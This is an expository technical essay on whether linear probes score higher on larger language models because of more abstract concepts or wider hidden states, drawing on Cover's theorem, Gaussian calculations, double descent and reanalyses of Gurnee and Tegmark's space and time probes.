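# Whether rising probe accuracy in larger models reflects abstraction or higher dimensionality

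## What a linear probe measures and why its rise with model size is ambiguous

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal states to predict a property of the network's input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or true. The network's weights don't change while the probe trains. If the probe does well on inputs outside its training set, the states contain information about the property that a weighted sum of their values can extract.

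Probes tend to score higher on larger language models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports results for 25 models on 67 sets of sentences. Probes succeeded on 13.4% of the sets for Pythia-14m, which has 14 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B, which has about a thousand times as many. Model size was the best predictor of the difference.

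Probe accuracy may rise with model size because larger models form more abstract concepts, or because their internal states are wider. A linear classifier with more coordinates can separate more labelings of the same inputs, whatever the labels mean. The rise alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct, or whether there is another cause.

### Hidden states and two kinds of probe

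A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it using the token itself and the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, and its number of coordinates is the width, written d. In Meta's Llama-2 models, released in 2023, width grows from 4,096 in the 7B model (7 billion parameters) to 8,192 in the 70B model.

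Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image network and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at different points. For a property with two values, their probe reduces to logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of d weights and b is an offset. The probe predicts class 1 whenever w·h + b is positive, so its boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to w. Training chooses w and b to make the known labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for instance, minimizes the average of −log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) over the training sentences plus α‖w‖², with α tuned on a separate development set. The probe has d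 + 1 adjustable parameters, so it becomes more flexible as the model gets wider.

The difference-of-means probe skips the optimization. Its direction is

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean hidden states of the two classes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, who used the name "mass-mean probe", preferred it for finding the direction along which a model encodes truth. Their worry about logistic regression was that it optimizes the boundary, which is a different job. Suppose some other feature varies independently of truth but lies along a direction that overlaps with truth's. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference and so ends up pointing away from the truth direction. The difference of means does not tilt, because the other feature averages out. (For test data from the same distribution as the training data, Marks and Tegmark put the tilt back in by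 multiplying by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, since it does help accuracy.) The class means fix w, so this probe cannot hunt for whatever direction best fits its labels, although in a wide space the means themselves can still pick up accidents of a small sample.

### One probing run

Marks and Tegmark's experiment shows the procedure. They started with labeled inputs, in one case true and false sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". They ran each sentence through the frozen model and saved a hidden state. Each sentence has one state per token and layer, so they had to choose a token. They chose the punctuation mark at the end because, in earlier tests, copying the state there from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one changed the model's true-or-false output.

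Researchers often take too little care in choosing the layer. Scores vary widely between layers, and a researcher who tries every layer and reports the best test score has used the test set to choose the layer. Larger models usually have more layers, which gives the researcher more scores to choose from. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, instead split the training data 80/20, chose the layer using the smaller part, refit the probe on all the training data, and scored it once on the test set.

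Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on a random 80% of a dataset and, when they tested on the same dataset, used the remaining 20%. Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen examples that the probe classifies correctly. Some studies instead report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

A random split keeps the test items out of training, but in the example above every test sentence is still about a city and a country and follows the same template. A probe's score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagined a probe that scores 87.8 and asked whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what the same probe scores on a simpler or random representation. Belinkov also stressed that a probe and its model are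 trained separately, so the probe can detect a property that the model never uses.

### Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for place and time

The best-known probe scores that rise with model size come from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). The paper is a useful example because its datasets are large, its results cover several model sizes, and other researchers have since re-examined them, although it is three years old and its models are far behind current ones.

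Gurnee and Tegmark fed Llama-2 the names of places, people, artworks and news events and took the hidden state at the last token of each name. Their probes predicted numbers (latitude and longitude, or a date), so they used ridge regression, which is the continuous-target counterpart of the penalized logistic probe. The score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. Perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. The table shows their results on held-out names, at a layer 60% of the way through each model.

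| What the probe predicts | Names in dataset | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Coordinates, places in the US | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Coordinates, places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
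| Publication date, news headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Probe accuracy rises with model size in every row. Gurnee and Tegmark took the results as evidence that language models learn "basic ingredients of a world model". They also suggested, based on the jump for New York City, that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

A probe with thousands of weights can memorize, so as one check they projected the states onto their largest principal components, the directions along which the states vary most, and trained probes with a hundredth or a thousandth as many weights. These probes needed relatively few components to predict the order of places and dates accurately, but more to reach a high R². They also tried small nonlinear networks as probes and found almost no improvement, which supports the claim that the information is linear but doesn't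 address the effect of width. They did not run a control task, which trains probes on random labels, or probe an untrained network.

Gurnee and Tegmark's most informative check addressed a different problem, which is that the probe might construct the map itself. A model might encode only which country each place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could add up those directions, weighting each by its country's latitude, and produce a decent latitude for every place even though the model contains no such map. So they left out one whole country, state, decade or similar block at a time, trained the probe on the rest and tested it on the missing block. They scored this by proximity error, the fraction of other names whose predicted positions are closer to a name's true position than its own prediction is. Chance is 0.5 and lower is better.

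Performance fell but stayed better than chance, though only barely for New York's boroughs. The effect of model size was mixed. For US places in the ordinary split, error fell from 0.144 in the 7B model to 0.121 in the 70B model. For states absent from the probe's training data, it fell only from 0.192 to 0.188, almost no improvement. For places worldwide, error was about the same across the three model sizes on both tests. Error on held-out headline periods did drop with size, from 0.264 to 0.200. However, leaving out a single year or decade is an easier test than leaving out a country, because the periods on either side remain in the training data.

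Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, repeated the worldwide probe on many more model families, including very small models, and again found R² rising with size. To try to rule out width as the cause, they joined each hidden state to a copy of itself, doubling the number of coordinates, and saw slightly worse scores. This does not settle much, because a copy adds coordinates but no new directions, so the probe can make exactly the same predictions as before. With ridge regression, the best solution splits each weight evenly between the two copies, which amounts to the original probe with half the penalty. A wider model can have new directions, and these could raise the probe's score without any increase in abstraction.

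### What a rising score could mean

The most ambitious interpretation of the rise is that larger models encode concepts more abstractly. A model's encoding of a concept is abstract if it runs along the same direction whatever else varies in the input. A truth direction would be abstract if a single direction w separated true from false statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and arithmetic, with or without the word "not". The idea comes from neuroscience, where Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) applied it to recordings of neurons in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* gives nearly the same definition, calling a variable abstract when its format does not depend on the other variables in the task. Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger Llama-2 models have "a more abstract notion of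 truth". On this view, the score rises because the larger model has one reusable direction where the smaller one had several partial ones, or none.

Probe accuracy could rise with model size simply because larger models have wider hidden states. With more dimensions, a linear probe can separate more of the possible labelings of a fixed set of inputs, and Cover's theorem gives the exact count. Alain and Bengio warned in 2016 that a probe with too many features could overfit, making its measurements meaningless. The risk depends on the number of labels. Gurnee and Tegmark had roughly 31,000 training places against at most 8,192 weights per predicted coordinate, and they scored the probe on unseen names, so memorization alone is a poor explanation for their results. Barenholtz's reanalysis supports this conclusion, since reducing Llama-2 7B's states from 4,096 dimensions to 300 principal components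 lowered R² by only 0.01 or 0.02. Overfitting is a much more serious concern in the many probing studies that have only a few hundred labels.

Probe accuracy also depends on factual knowledge, because the labels in these datasets describe the world and a model can place a town correctly only if it learned something about that town in training. Two models could encode latitude along equally good directions and still get different scores because one never learned where half the places are. I would expect this to matter most for obscure names, which fits the results for New York City. Its entities are the most obscure, and it had the lowest scores and the largest relative gain for the 70B model.

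Probes scored much higher on Llama-2 than on Pythia, an older model family. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected this was because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Width cannot explain the gap between Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2 7B, since both are 4,096 dimensions wide.

Finally, a larger model's states may contain more cues that correlate with the label but aren't the concept itself. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports an extreme case, though at a single model size: a probe distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% accuracy, and differences in the problems' format explained all of it. Barenholtz tested how well word associations alone predict place and time by replacing Llama-2's states with static word vectors, which reflect the words that tend to appear near a given word and involve no processing of context.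 These vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. Llama-2 7B did much better, at 0.87 and 0.78, but most of its advantage came from getting the country or century right. Guessing the average position of a place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 or more, so a probe can score very high without locating places within their countries.

These explanations can all be true at once. A 70B model is wider than a 7B model, has learned more facts, and may also encode some concepts more abstractly. Even abstraction and high dimensionality can occur together, as Bernardi and colleagues found in neural representations in monkeys. The practical question is how much of a given rise each explanation accounts for.

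The answer matters most to people who want to use probes on models stronger than the ones they have tested. Probe error changes regularly enough with model size that Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, could predict a larger model's error from smaller models, but that forecast applies only to inputs like those in the test. If accuracy rises because of a reusable direction, there is some reason to hope that a probe trained on statements people can check will also work on statements they cannot. If it rises because of width or correlated cues, test accuracy can keep rising without the probe improving on other inputs. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes of writers' language proficiency. Larger models generally gave better probes on familiar collections of text, but accuracy dropped on unfamiliar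 ones, where the best model varied so irregularly from layer to layer that no size was consistently best.

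## How many labelings a given width can separate

There are 2^N ways to label N inputs with two classes, most of them meaningless. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of these labelings a linear classifier can fit. Textbooks usually call the result Cover's function-counting theorem and date it to 1965, when Cover published it in a journal. Cover noted that several others had already proved it, all with variants of an argument by the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli.

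For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number of labelings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

C(N, d) = 2 · Σ binom(N − 1, k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, d − 1

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and is 0 when k is larger than n. Dividing by 2^N gives the fraction of labelings that are separable. When N is no larger than d, the fraction is 1, so a probe can fit any labeling whatever.

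A probe with no offset b corresponds to a hyperplane through the origin. Adding an offset is the same as giving every point an extra coordinate equal to 1, so a probe with an offset separates C(N, d + 1) labelings.

Points are in general position when every set of d or fewer of them is linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For a probe with an offset on two-dimensional data, this means that no three points lie on a line. Three points on a line reduce the number of separable labelings because no straight boundary can put the middle one on one side and the outer two on the other. Points drawn at random are in general position with probability 1, as long as no hyperplane through the origin has positive probability.

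### The recursion and a small case

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short version of the proof, which adds one point at a time to a separable labeling of N points. If one of the hyperplanes that produce the labeling passes through the new point, shifting that hyperplane slightly can put the point in either class, so the old labeling extends to two new ones. Otherwise, the new point is on the same side of all these hyperplanes, and the old labeling extends to only one.

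The new total is therefore the old total plus the number of old labelings that a hyperplane through the new point can produce. Forcing the hyperplane through a point uses up one degree of freedom. It amounts to projecting the other points into d − 1 dimensions and separating them there, so

C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

This recursion is the rule for building Pascal's triangle, which is where the binomial coefficients come from. It starts from C(1, d) = 2, since a single point can take either label.

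For four points in the plane, the formula with an offset gives C(4, 3) = 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labelings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labelings that a line can't separate are those in which diagonally opposite corners match and adjacent corners differ. These are the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and its complement. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the count is still 14, and the two inseparable labelings are those in which the inner point's label differs from the other three. If three of the points lie on a line, the count drops to 12.

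Levin (2026) remarks in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* that XOR, which can't be linearly separated in two dimensions, is trivial to separate in two thousand. The extra coordinates help only if they add new directions. If each corner (x₁, x₂) of the square gets a third coordinate equal to x₁x₂, all 16 labelings become separable. If the third coordinate is x₁ + x₂ instead, the corners still lie in a plane, so the count stays at 14. The copied coordinates in Godey and colleagues' test also add no new directions.

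### Two thousand statements

For a dataset of 2,000 statements, the fraction of separable labelings is about 1.6 in a million at d = 896 (2 in a million with an offset), exactly one half at d = 1,000, and 1 at d = 3,584. Orhan's approximation for large N gives nearly the same values. In an equivalent form, it is

fraction ≈ Φ((2d − N) / √N)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

These are realistic widths. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B is 896 wide, and Qwen2.5-7B is 3,584 wide. A width of exactly 1,000 is unusual, but Pythia-410M is 1,024 wide, and at that width 86% of the labelings are separable.

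The halfway point is always at N = 2d. One convenient set of points is enough to show why, because all sets of N points in general position have the same number of separable labelings. Suppose each of N numbers t on a line is represented by the vector (1, t, t², …, t^(d−1)). A probe without an offset then outputs a polynomial in t of degree at most d − 1, which can change sign at most d − 1 times. The probe can therefore fit a labeling if and only if the label switches at most d − 1 times along the line.

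There are N − 1 gaps between neighboring points where the label could switch. If the labels are random, each gap has a switch with probability one half, like a coin landing heads. The fraction of separable labelings is therefore the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses. When N = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so at most d − 1 heads means fewer heads than tails. An odd number of tosses can't tie, so this probability is exactly one half.

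The transition is also sharp. The number of heads in 1,999 tosses has a standard deviation of about 22, so the fraction rises from 1% at d = 948 to 99% at d = 1,052. Cover described the threshold as a storage capacity. If randomly labeled points arrive one at a time, a hyperplane can separate the first 2d of them on average, or two per weight. Experiments by Koford and Brown had suggested the same figure. Learning theorists more often quote the VC dimension, the largest number of points for which some arrangement makes every labeling separable. For hyperplanes through the origin, the VC dimension is d, half the storage capacity. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) compares the two measures.

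When a study probes models of several sizes with one dataset, N stays fixed while d grows, so the models can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The table shows the fraction of labelings that a probe without an offset can separate, calculated from Cover's formula.

| Inputs (N) | Qwen2.5-0.5B (d = 896) | Qwen2.5-7B (d = 3,584) | Llama-2 70B (d = 8,192) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
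| 2,000 | 0.0000016 | 1 | 1 |
| 7,000 | almost 0 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| 20,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Suppose a probe fits all 2,000 training labels perfectly in both Qwen models. In the 0.5B model, this is strong evidence that the labels are related to how the states are arranged, since a random labeling would almost never fit. The relation could still be superficial, such as sentence length. In the 7B model, a perfect fit is no evidence of such a relation, because any labels would fit.

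Cover's formula counts only the labelings that a hyperplane separates without error, and Cover left those separable with a few errors to later work. A probe trained on somewhat more examples than its capacity can still get most random labels right. Training accuracy on random labels therefore rises more gradually with width than the table might suggest, but it rises even if the larger model has learned nothing more about the concept.

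### States that span fewer dimensions

Hidden states may not be in general position, and then fewer labelings are separable. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, replace the width with two numbers that describe the points. One is the rank r, the number of dimensions the points span. The other is s, the largest number such that every set of s points is linearly independent. If s equals r, the number of separable labelings is exactly C(N, r). If s is smaller than r but above zero, the count lies strictly between C(N, s) and C(N, r).

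The width d doesn't appear in either case. If 2,000 states from Qwen2.5-7B spanned only 896 dimensions and were otherwise in general position, a probe could separate no more of their labelings than it could in a model 896 wide.

The count can fall well below C(N, r). When a line through the origin separates ten points scattered over the two axes of a plane, all the points on the positive half of an axis must get the same label, and those on the negative half must get the opposite one. That leaves one binary choice per axis, so only 4 labelings are separable, however many points there are. Ten points in general position in the plane would allow 20.

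The data's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the dataset, is the wrong dimension to use here. The curve (1, t, t², …, t^(d−1)) is one-dimensional, but it spans all d dimensions and its points have the full C(N, d) separable labelings. For data made up of several pieces, Häberle and Bölcskei proved that the capacity is twice the number of dimensions spanned by the piece that spans the fewest. A dataset spread over many pieces can exceed this figure, because their definition requires at least half the labelings to be separable for almost every choice of N points, including choices that all come from that one piece.

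I would be careful about applying this result to language models, because rank counts a direction fully even if the states barely vary along it. Real states are likely to vary at least slightly in most directions, which would make their rank high and bring the number of separable labelings back toward Cover's count. A probe would need very large weights to use those slight variations, and the usual penalty discourages large weights. Unlike function counting, measures of effective dimension discount directions with little variation.

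### Clusters of related inputs

Probing datasets often contain many statements about the same city, or many paraphrases of the same claim, and the hidden states for these may form clusters. If all the states in a cluster share a label, the probe has far fewer independent labels to fit. But if two nearly identical states have opposite labels, the hyperplane must pass between them, which may be possible in principle but is hard for a penalized probe.

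Theoretical neuroscientists have studied shared labels using a measure called manifold capacity, where a "manifold" is the cloud of states belonging to one class or object. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, describe a way to simulate it. Give each of P clouds a random label, project all of them onto a random subspace, and check whether a hyperplane can separate them. The capacity is roughly P divided by the smallest number of dimensions in which separation still usually succeeds. If each cloud is a single point, this is Cover's two per dimension. For larger clouds, Chou and colleagues give the approximation

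capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

where R is the cloud's radius relative to the distance of its center from the origin, and D is the number of dimensions it varies along. (The formula fails for very small clouds, since it grows without limit as R shrinks, while the true capacity cannot exceed 2.)

With R = 1 and D = 10, the capacity is 0.2 clouds per dimension, a tenth of the figure for points. Qwen2.5-0.5B's width of 896 is then enough for about 179 clouds. So if 2,000 statements formed 100 such clouds, each with a single label, a probe on this model could separate nearly every labeling of the clouds, but almost no labeling of 2,000 independent points. A researcher who compares the width with the number of statements could badly underestimate how easily the probe can memorize.

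The geometry can also change while the width stays the same. Chou and colleagues found that capacity rose as image networks learned features useful for their task, because the clouds became easier to separate. Capacity per dimension is therefore more informative than a perfect fit, although different geometries can have the same capacity. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, point out that clouds with a large radius and few dimensions can have the same capacity as clouds with a small radius and many dimensions, and that correlations between clouds also affect capacity.

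### Points the probe has not seen

Cover's theorem concerns only the points used to fit the probe. A probe that can fit any labeling of 2,000 statements may classify a new statement correctly or incorrectly, and the number of separable labelings doesn't predict which.

Cover did work out how often the training points determine a new point's label at all. A new point is ambiguous if two hyperplanes both fit the training labels but disagree about it. As in the recursion, this happens exactly when a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point. For a probe with an offset and a randomly chosen separable labeling, the probability of ambiguity is

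C(N, d) / C(N, d + 1)

The probability that a new point is ambiguous is 1 when the number of training points, N, is no larger than the width, d. When d is large, the probability stays close to 1 until N reaches about 2d, then falls slowly, roughly as d / (N − d). Half of new points are ambiguous at N = 3d, and a tenth at N = 11d. With 2,000 training statements, every new statement is ambiguous at a width of 3,584, and about 80% are at a width of 896, even though very few labelings are separable at that smaller width.

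The probe can still guess well despite this ambiguity. Cover's calculation assumes random labels and leaves out two things that help real classifiers: points of the same class tend to cluster, and training tends to place the hyperplane midway between the classes. Both affect which of the many possible hyperplanes the probe learns, and therefore whether extra width raises or lowers its held-out accuracy.

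## When extra width raises accuracy on unseen examples

If the labels are random and the test inputs are independent of the training inputs, a probe's held-out accuracy is at chance at any width. Suppose a coin toss decides each label. A wide probe may fit every training label, but its weights contain no information about the tosses for new inputs, so on average it gets half of them right. Cover's count explains why training accuracy rises with width, but a rise in held-out accuracy needs further explanation.

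A probe can be much more accurate on its training examples than on unseen ones. In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, random weights and trained a linear probe on its states to classify the sentiment of 300 tweets. Over 50 random splits of the data, the probe averaged 85.7% on the training tweets and 57.8% on 59 others. With GPT-2's real weights, the averages were 95.3% and 86.3%. The real network's advantage was therefore about 10 points on the training tweets and more than 28 on new ones. On its best split, the random network reached 76% on new tweets, so a result from one small test set can also be misleading.

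### Two classes with Gaussian noise

A simple model is enough to calculate both accuracies. Let each hidden state h consist of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and let coin tosses assign the N training labels, yᵢ = +1 or −1. Up to scale, the difference-of-means probe then has the direction

w = (1/N) · Σ yᵢhᵢ

The probe classifies training example j correctly when yⱼ(w·hⱼ) is positive. Because the sum includes example j itself, this quantity contains the term ‖hⱼ‖²/N, which is about d/N. The other N − 1 examples add noise with a standard deviation of about √(d/N). The ratio of the two is √(d/N), so

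training accuracy ≈ Φ(√(d/N))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For N = 1,000, this is 76% at d = 512 and 98% at d = 4,096. A new example has no term of its own in the sum. Only the noise is left, and accuracy is 50%.

Now suppose the classes really do differ. Put their centers at μ and −μ, where μ has length s, and keep the same noise around each. Since the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, s is the signal-to-noise ratio. The probe's direction becomes μ + ε, where ε is the average of N noise vectors and has a squared length of about d/N. For a new example, y(w·h) has a mean of about s² and a standard deviation equal to the length of w, which is about √(s² + d/N). Therefore

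held-out accuracy ≈ Φ(s² / √(s² + d/N))

The d/N term still applies to training examples, raising training accuracy to about Φ(√(s² + d/N)). The table shows training accuracy and accuracy on unseen examples for 1,000 training labels. In the fixed-signal columns, s is 1.5 at every width. In the last column, s starts at 1.5 and s² grows in proportion to width.

| Width (d) | Random labels, training | Random labels, held-out | Fixed signal, training | Fixed signal, held-out | Growing signal, held-out |
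|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 76% | 50% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 84% | 50% | 96% | 89% | 97% |
| 2,048 | 92% | 50% | 98% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 4,096 | 98% | 50% | 99% | 81% | over 99.9% |

If the signal is fixed, widening the states lowers the probe's accuracy on new examples even as its training accuracy rises. The extra coordinates contain only noise, but the probe still estimates a class difference in each of them, and the errors add up. More labels shrink these errors, so accuracy at a width of 4,096 returns to 91% with 8,000 labels and would reach Φ(s), or 93%, with unlimited labels.

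If every new coordinate separates the classes as well as the old ones did, s² grows in proportion to width and accuracy approaches 100%. But s² can grow much more slowly than width without accuracy falling. When width increases eightfold, from 512 to 4,096, s² has to rise only 69%, from 2.25 to about 3.8, to keep accuracy at 91%. (When d/N is large, the s² needed to keep accuracy constant grows roughly as the square root of d.) A probe on a wider model can therefore be more accurate even if the model doesn't contain much more label-related information.

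The formula counts any difference between the class means toward s², including differences unrelated to the concept.

### How width can still lift held-out scores

The chance result for random labels assumes that test inputs are independent of training inputs, and in many datasets they aren't. In a part-of-speech tagging dataset, for example, the word "the" appears many times, so a random split puts it in both the training and test sets. A probe can then do well on the test set by memorizing each word's label. Suppose half the test inputs in the Gaussian model are exact repeats of training inputs, with the same random labels. The probe matches its training accuracy on the repeats and gets half of the rest right, so its test accuracy is 63% at a width of 512 and 74% at 4,096. Memorization accounts for the entire 11-point rise. Control tasks can reveal this memorization because each word has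 the same random label in training and test.

Width can also help on entirely new inputs if the extra coordinates are nonlinear functions of the input, like the product that made XOR separable. The network doesn't have to learn these functions, because a large enough collection of random ones will usually contain some useful combinations.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, expanded 300-dimensional word vectors to 4,096 dimensions with a random matrix and then pooled them into one vector per sentence. Accuracy rose from 81.5% to 88.8% at classifying questions by type, but only from 77.3% to 77.4% at classifying the sentiment of movie reviews. Multiplying by a matrix adds no new directions, so any new ones must come from nonlinear steps, such as keeping only the largest value in each coordinate across the sentence. Comparing a trained model with a random network of the same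 width shows how much of the trained model's score random features can produce.

A wider state may also preserve more of the input. Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, analyzed an example in which a set of latent numbers describes each input and the label depends on their weighted sum. The probe receives only the plus or minus signs of many random mixtures of these numbers. One sign contains little information, but thousands together reveal a lot about the latent numbers, so a wider state can support a better probe even though nothing has learned the concept. With three labeled examples per latent number and the best penalty, however, a logistic probe's error levels off at about 16% as width grows.

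Random networks help reveal this effect too, since they also preserve much of their input. A more direct test is to give every probe the same number of dimensions. If probes on the larger model are still more accurate, its ability to retain more of the input is a less likely explanation.

Correlated cues are harder to detect because they also raise accuracy on new examples that contain the same cues. The tweets that Vargas and colleagues used came from a dataset with a large part labeled using emoticons and a small part labeled by hand. A probe on the random-weight GPT-2, trained on 200 tweets from each part, identified which part a new tweet came from 86.9% of the time. On sentiment, the same network was barely above chance. If a researcher had taken the positive tweets from one part and the negative tweets from the other, a probe could have scored about 87% on "sentiment" by using each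 tweet's source.

Larger models may pick up more of these cues. Vargas and colleagues plotted the two parts of the dataset using states from six pretrained models, and the parts tended to look more separate in the larger ones. They treat this only as a correlation, since the models also differed in architecture and training data. A random train-test split can't expose a cue that is present in both the training and test sets, so a researcher has to test the probe under new conditions where the cue is missing or predicts the opposite label.

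### The dip when width matches the number of labels

The Gaussian calculations so far have used the difference-of-means probe. A probe that optimizes its fit can behave much more erratically as width changes, especially without a penalty on large weights.

The clearest case is least squares, which fits the probe's outputs as closely as possible to labels of +1 and −1. When d is well below N, there are many more labels than weights, so the probe averages over the noise. When d equals N, exactly one set of weights fits all the labels, including their noise. In a sample of that size, the inputs hardly vary along some directions, and fitting the labels along those directions takes very large weights, which make predictions for new inputs inaccurate. When d is larger than N, infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels. Software usually returns the set with the smallest weights, and these shrink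 as extra coordinates add more ways to fit the labels.

For the two Gaussian classes, unpenalized least squares multiplies the quantity inside Φ in the held-out formula by √(1 − d/N) when d is below N, and by √(1 − N/d) when d is above N. Both factors fall to zero at d = N, where accuracy drops to chance. The next table applies these factors to the widths of five Pythia models, again with 1,000 labels and s = 1.5. Its scores are calculated for hypothetical states in which the concept is equally clear at every model size.

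| Model with this width | Width (d) | Difference of means | Unpenalized least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 91% | 83% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 90% | 73% |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 89% | 58% |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 86% | 78% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 81% | 78% |

A researcher who started at 410M would see accuracy jump by 20 points at the next size. The jump would occur because the 410M model's width is about equal to the number of labels, but it could easily be mistaken for the point where the concept emerges. With 2,000 labels, the dip would move to the 1B model, so changing the number of labels is an easy way to check for it.

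Logistic regression's accuracy dips at a different width. Gerace and colleagues found that the test error peaks where the training data become linearly separable, which for effectively random labels is Cover's threshold of d = N/2. When the labels reflect real structure in the data, the data become separable at a smaller width. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, derived the threshold for the same two Gaussian classes and showed that it never exceeds d = N/2. With s = 1.5 and 1,000 labels, their formula gives a width of about 130. Most language models are far wider than that, so a logistic probe trained on 1,000 labels for a clear concept is usually well past its error peak.

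Beyond the peak, test error depends on how the signal grows with width. When Deng and colleagues let s² rise in proportion to width, test error kept falling after the peak and reached its lowest value overall there. When extra coordinates had diminishing returns, error fell for a while and then could rise again. Researchers call this pattern "double descent" because test error falls on both sides of the peak.

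Penalizing large weights makes the peak smaller, as Gerace and colleagues showed for the square loss. The right strength depends on the width, the number of labels and the signal, so a study of several model sizes should tune the penalty for each one. Using the same weak penalty for every model could remove the peak for some and leave it in place for others.

### When higher dimension really helps

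*Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) describes a setting in which higher dimension is a real advantage. The paper explains how a network or a brain can learn a new category from a few examples. It studies a rule that averages the examples of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average. This rule is a difference-of-means probe with its boundary halfway between the two means.

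The error on new examples of class a is 1 − Φ(SNR), where the main terms are

SNR = ½ · [Δ² + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(D·m) + O_b/m + O_a)

Here m is the number of training examples per class, and R_a² is the average squared distance of class a's states from their center. Δ² is the squared distance between the two centers, divided by R_a². The second term in the numerator is a bias against whichever class is more spread out. O_a and O_b measure how much each class varies along the line joining the centers, where variation reduces accuracy most.

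D is the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension. If Rᵢ² is the variance of class a along its i-th principal direction,

D = (Σ Rᵢ²)² / Σ Rᵢ⁴

A class that varies equally along k directions, and not at all along the others, has D = k. The rule compares a new state's distances to the two averages. In a few dimensions, those distances vary a lot from one draw of training examples to the next, but in many dimensions the variations tend to cancel, so a larger D shrinks the first noise term, 1/(D·m). Averaging more examples also shrinks this term, so a larger D helps most when labels are scarce. The O_a term doesn't shrink with more examples, which is why this rule eventually becomes less accurate than a probe that can tilt its boundary.

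This is consistent with the earlier result that extra width lowers accuracy when the signal is fixed, because the two results hold different quantities constant. In the Gaussian model, each new coordinate adds a unit of noise, so R_a² equals d and Δ² equals 4s²/d, which shrinks with width when s² is fixed. Sorscher and colleagues consider spreading the same total variation over more dimensions while Δ² stays the same. In the Gaussian model, Δ² stays the same only if s² grows in proportion to width, as in the last column of the first table.

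The two formulas agree exactly when the short version includes a term that Sorscher and colleagues omit. Kishida's review, *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, gives the full expression, including this term, which measures how much the two classes vary along the same directions. The term is usually small, but with equal noise in every direction it is as large as 1/(D·m).

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet50, an image network trained on 1,000 categories, using 1,000 categories that were not in its training data. The rule distinguished pairs of the new categories with 98.6% accuracy when given five images per category and 92.0% when given one. Width alone doesn't explain this accuracy, because an untrained ResNet50 has the same 2,048 coordinates in its last hidden layer but reached only about 56% with five images.

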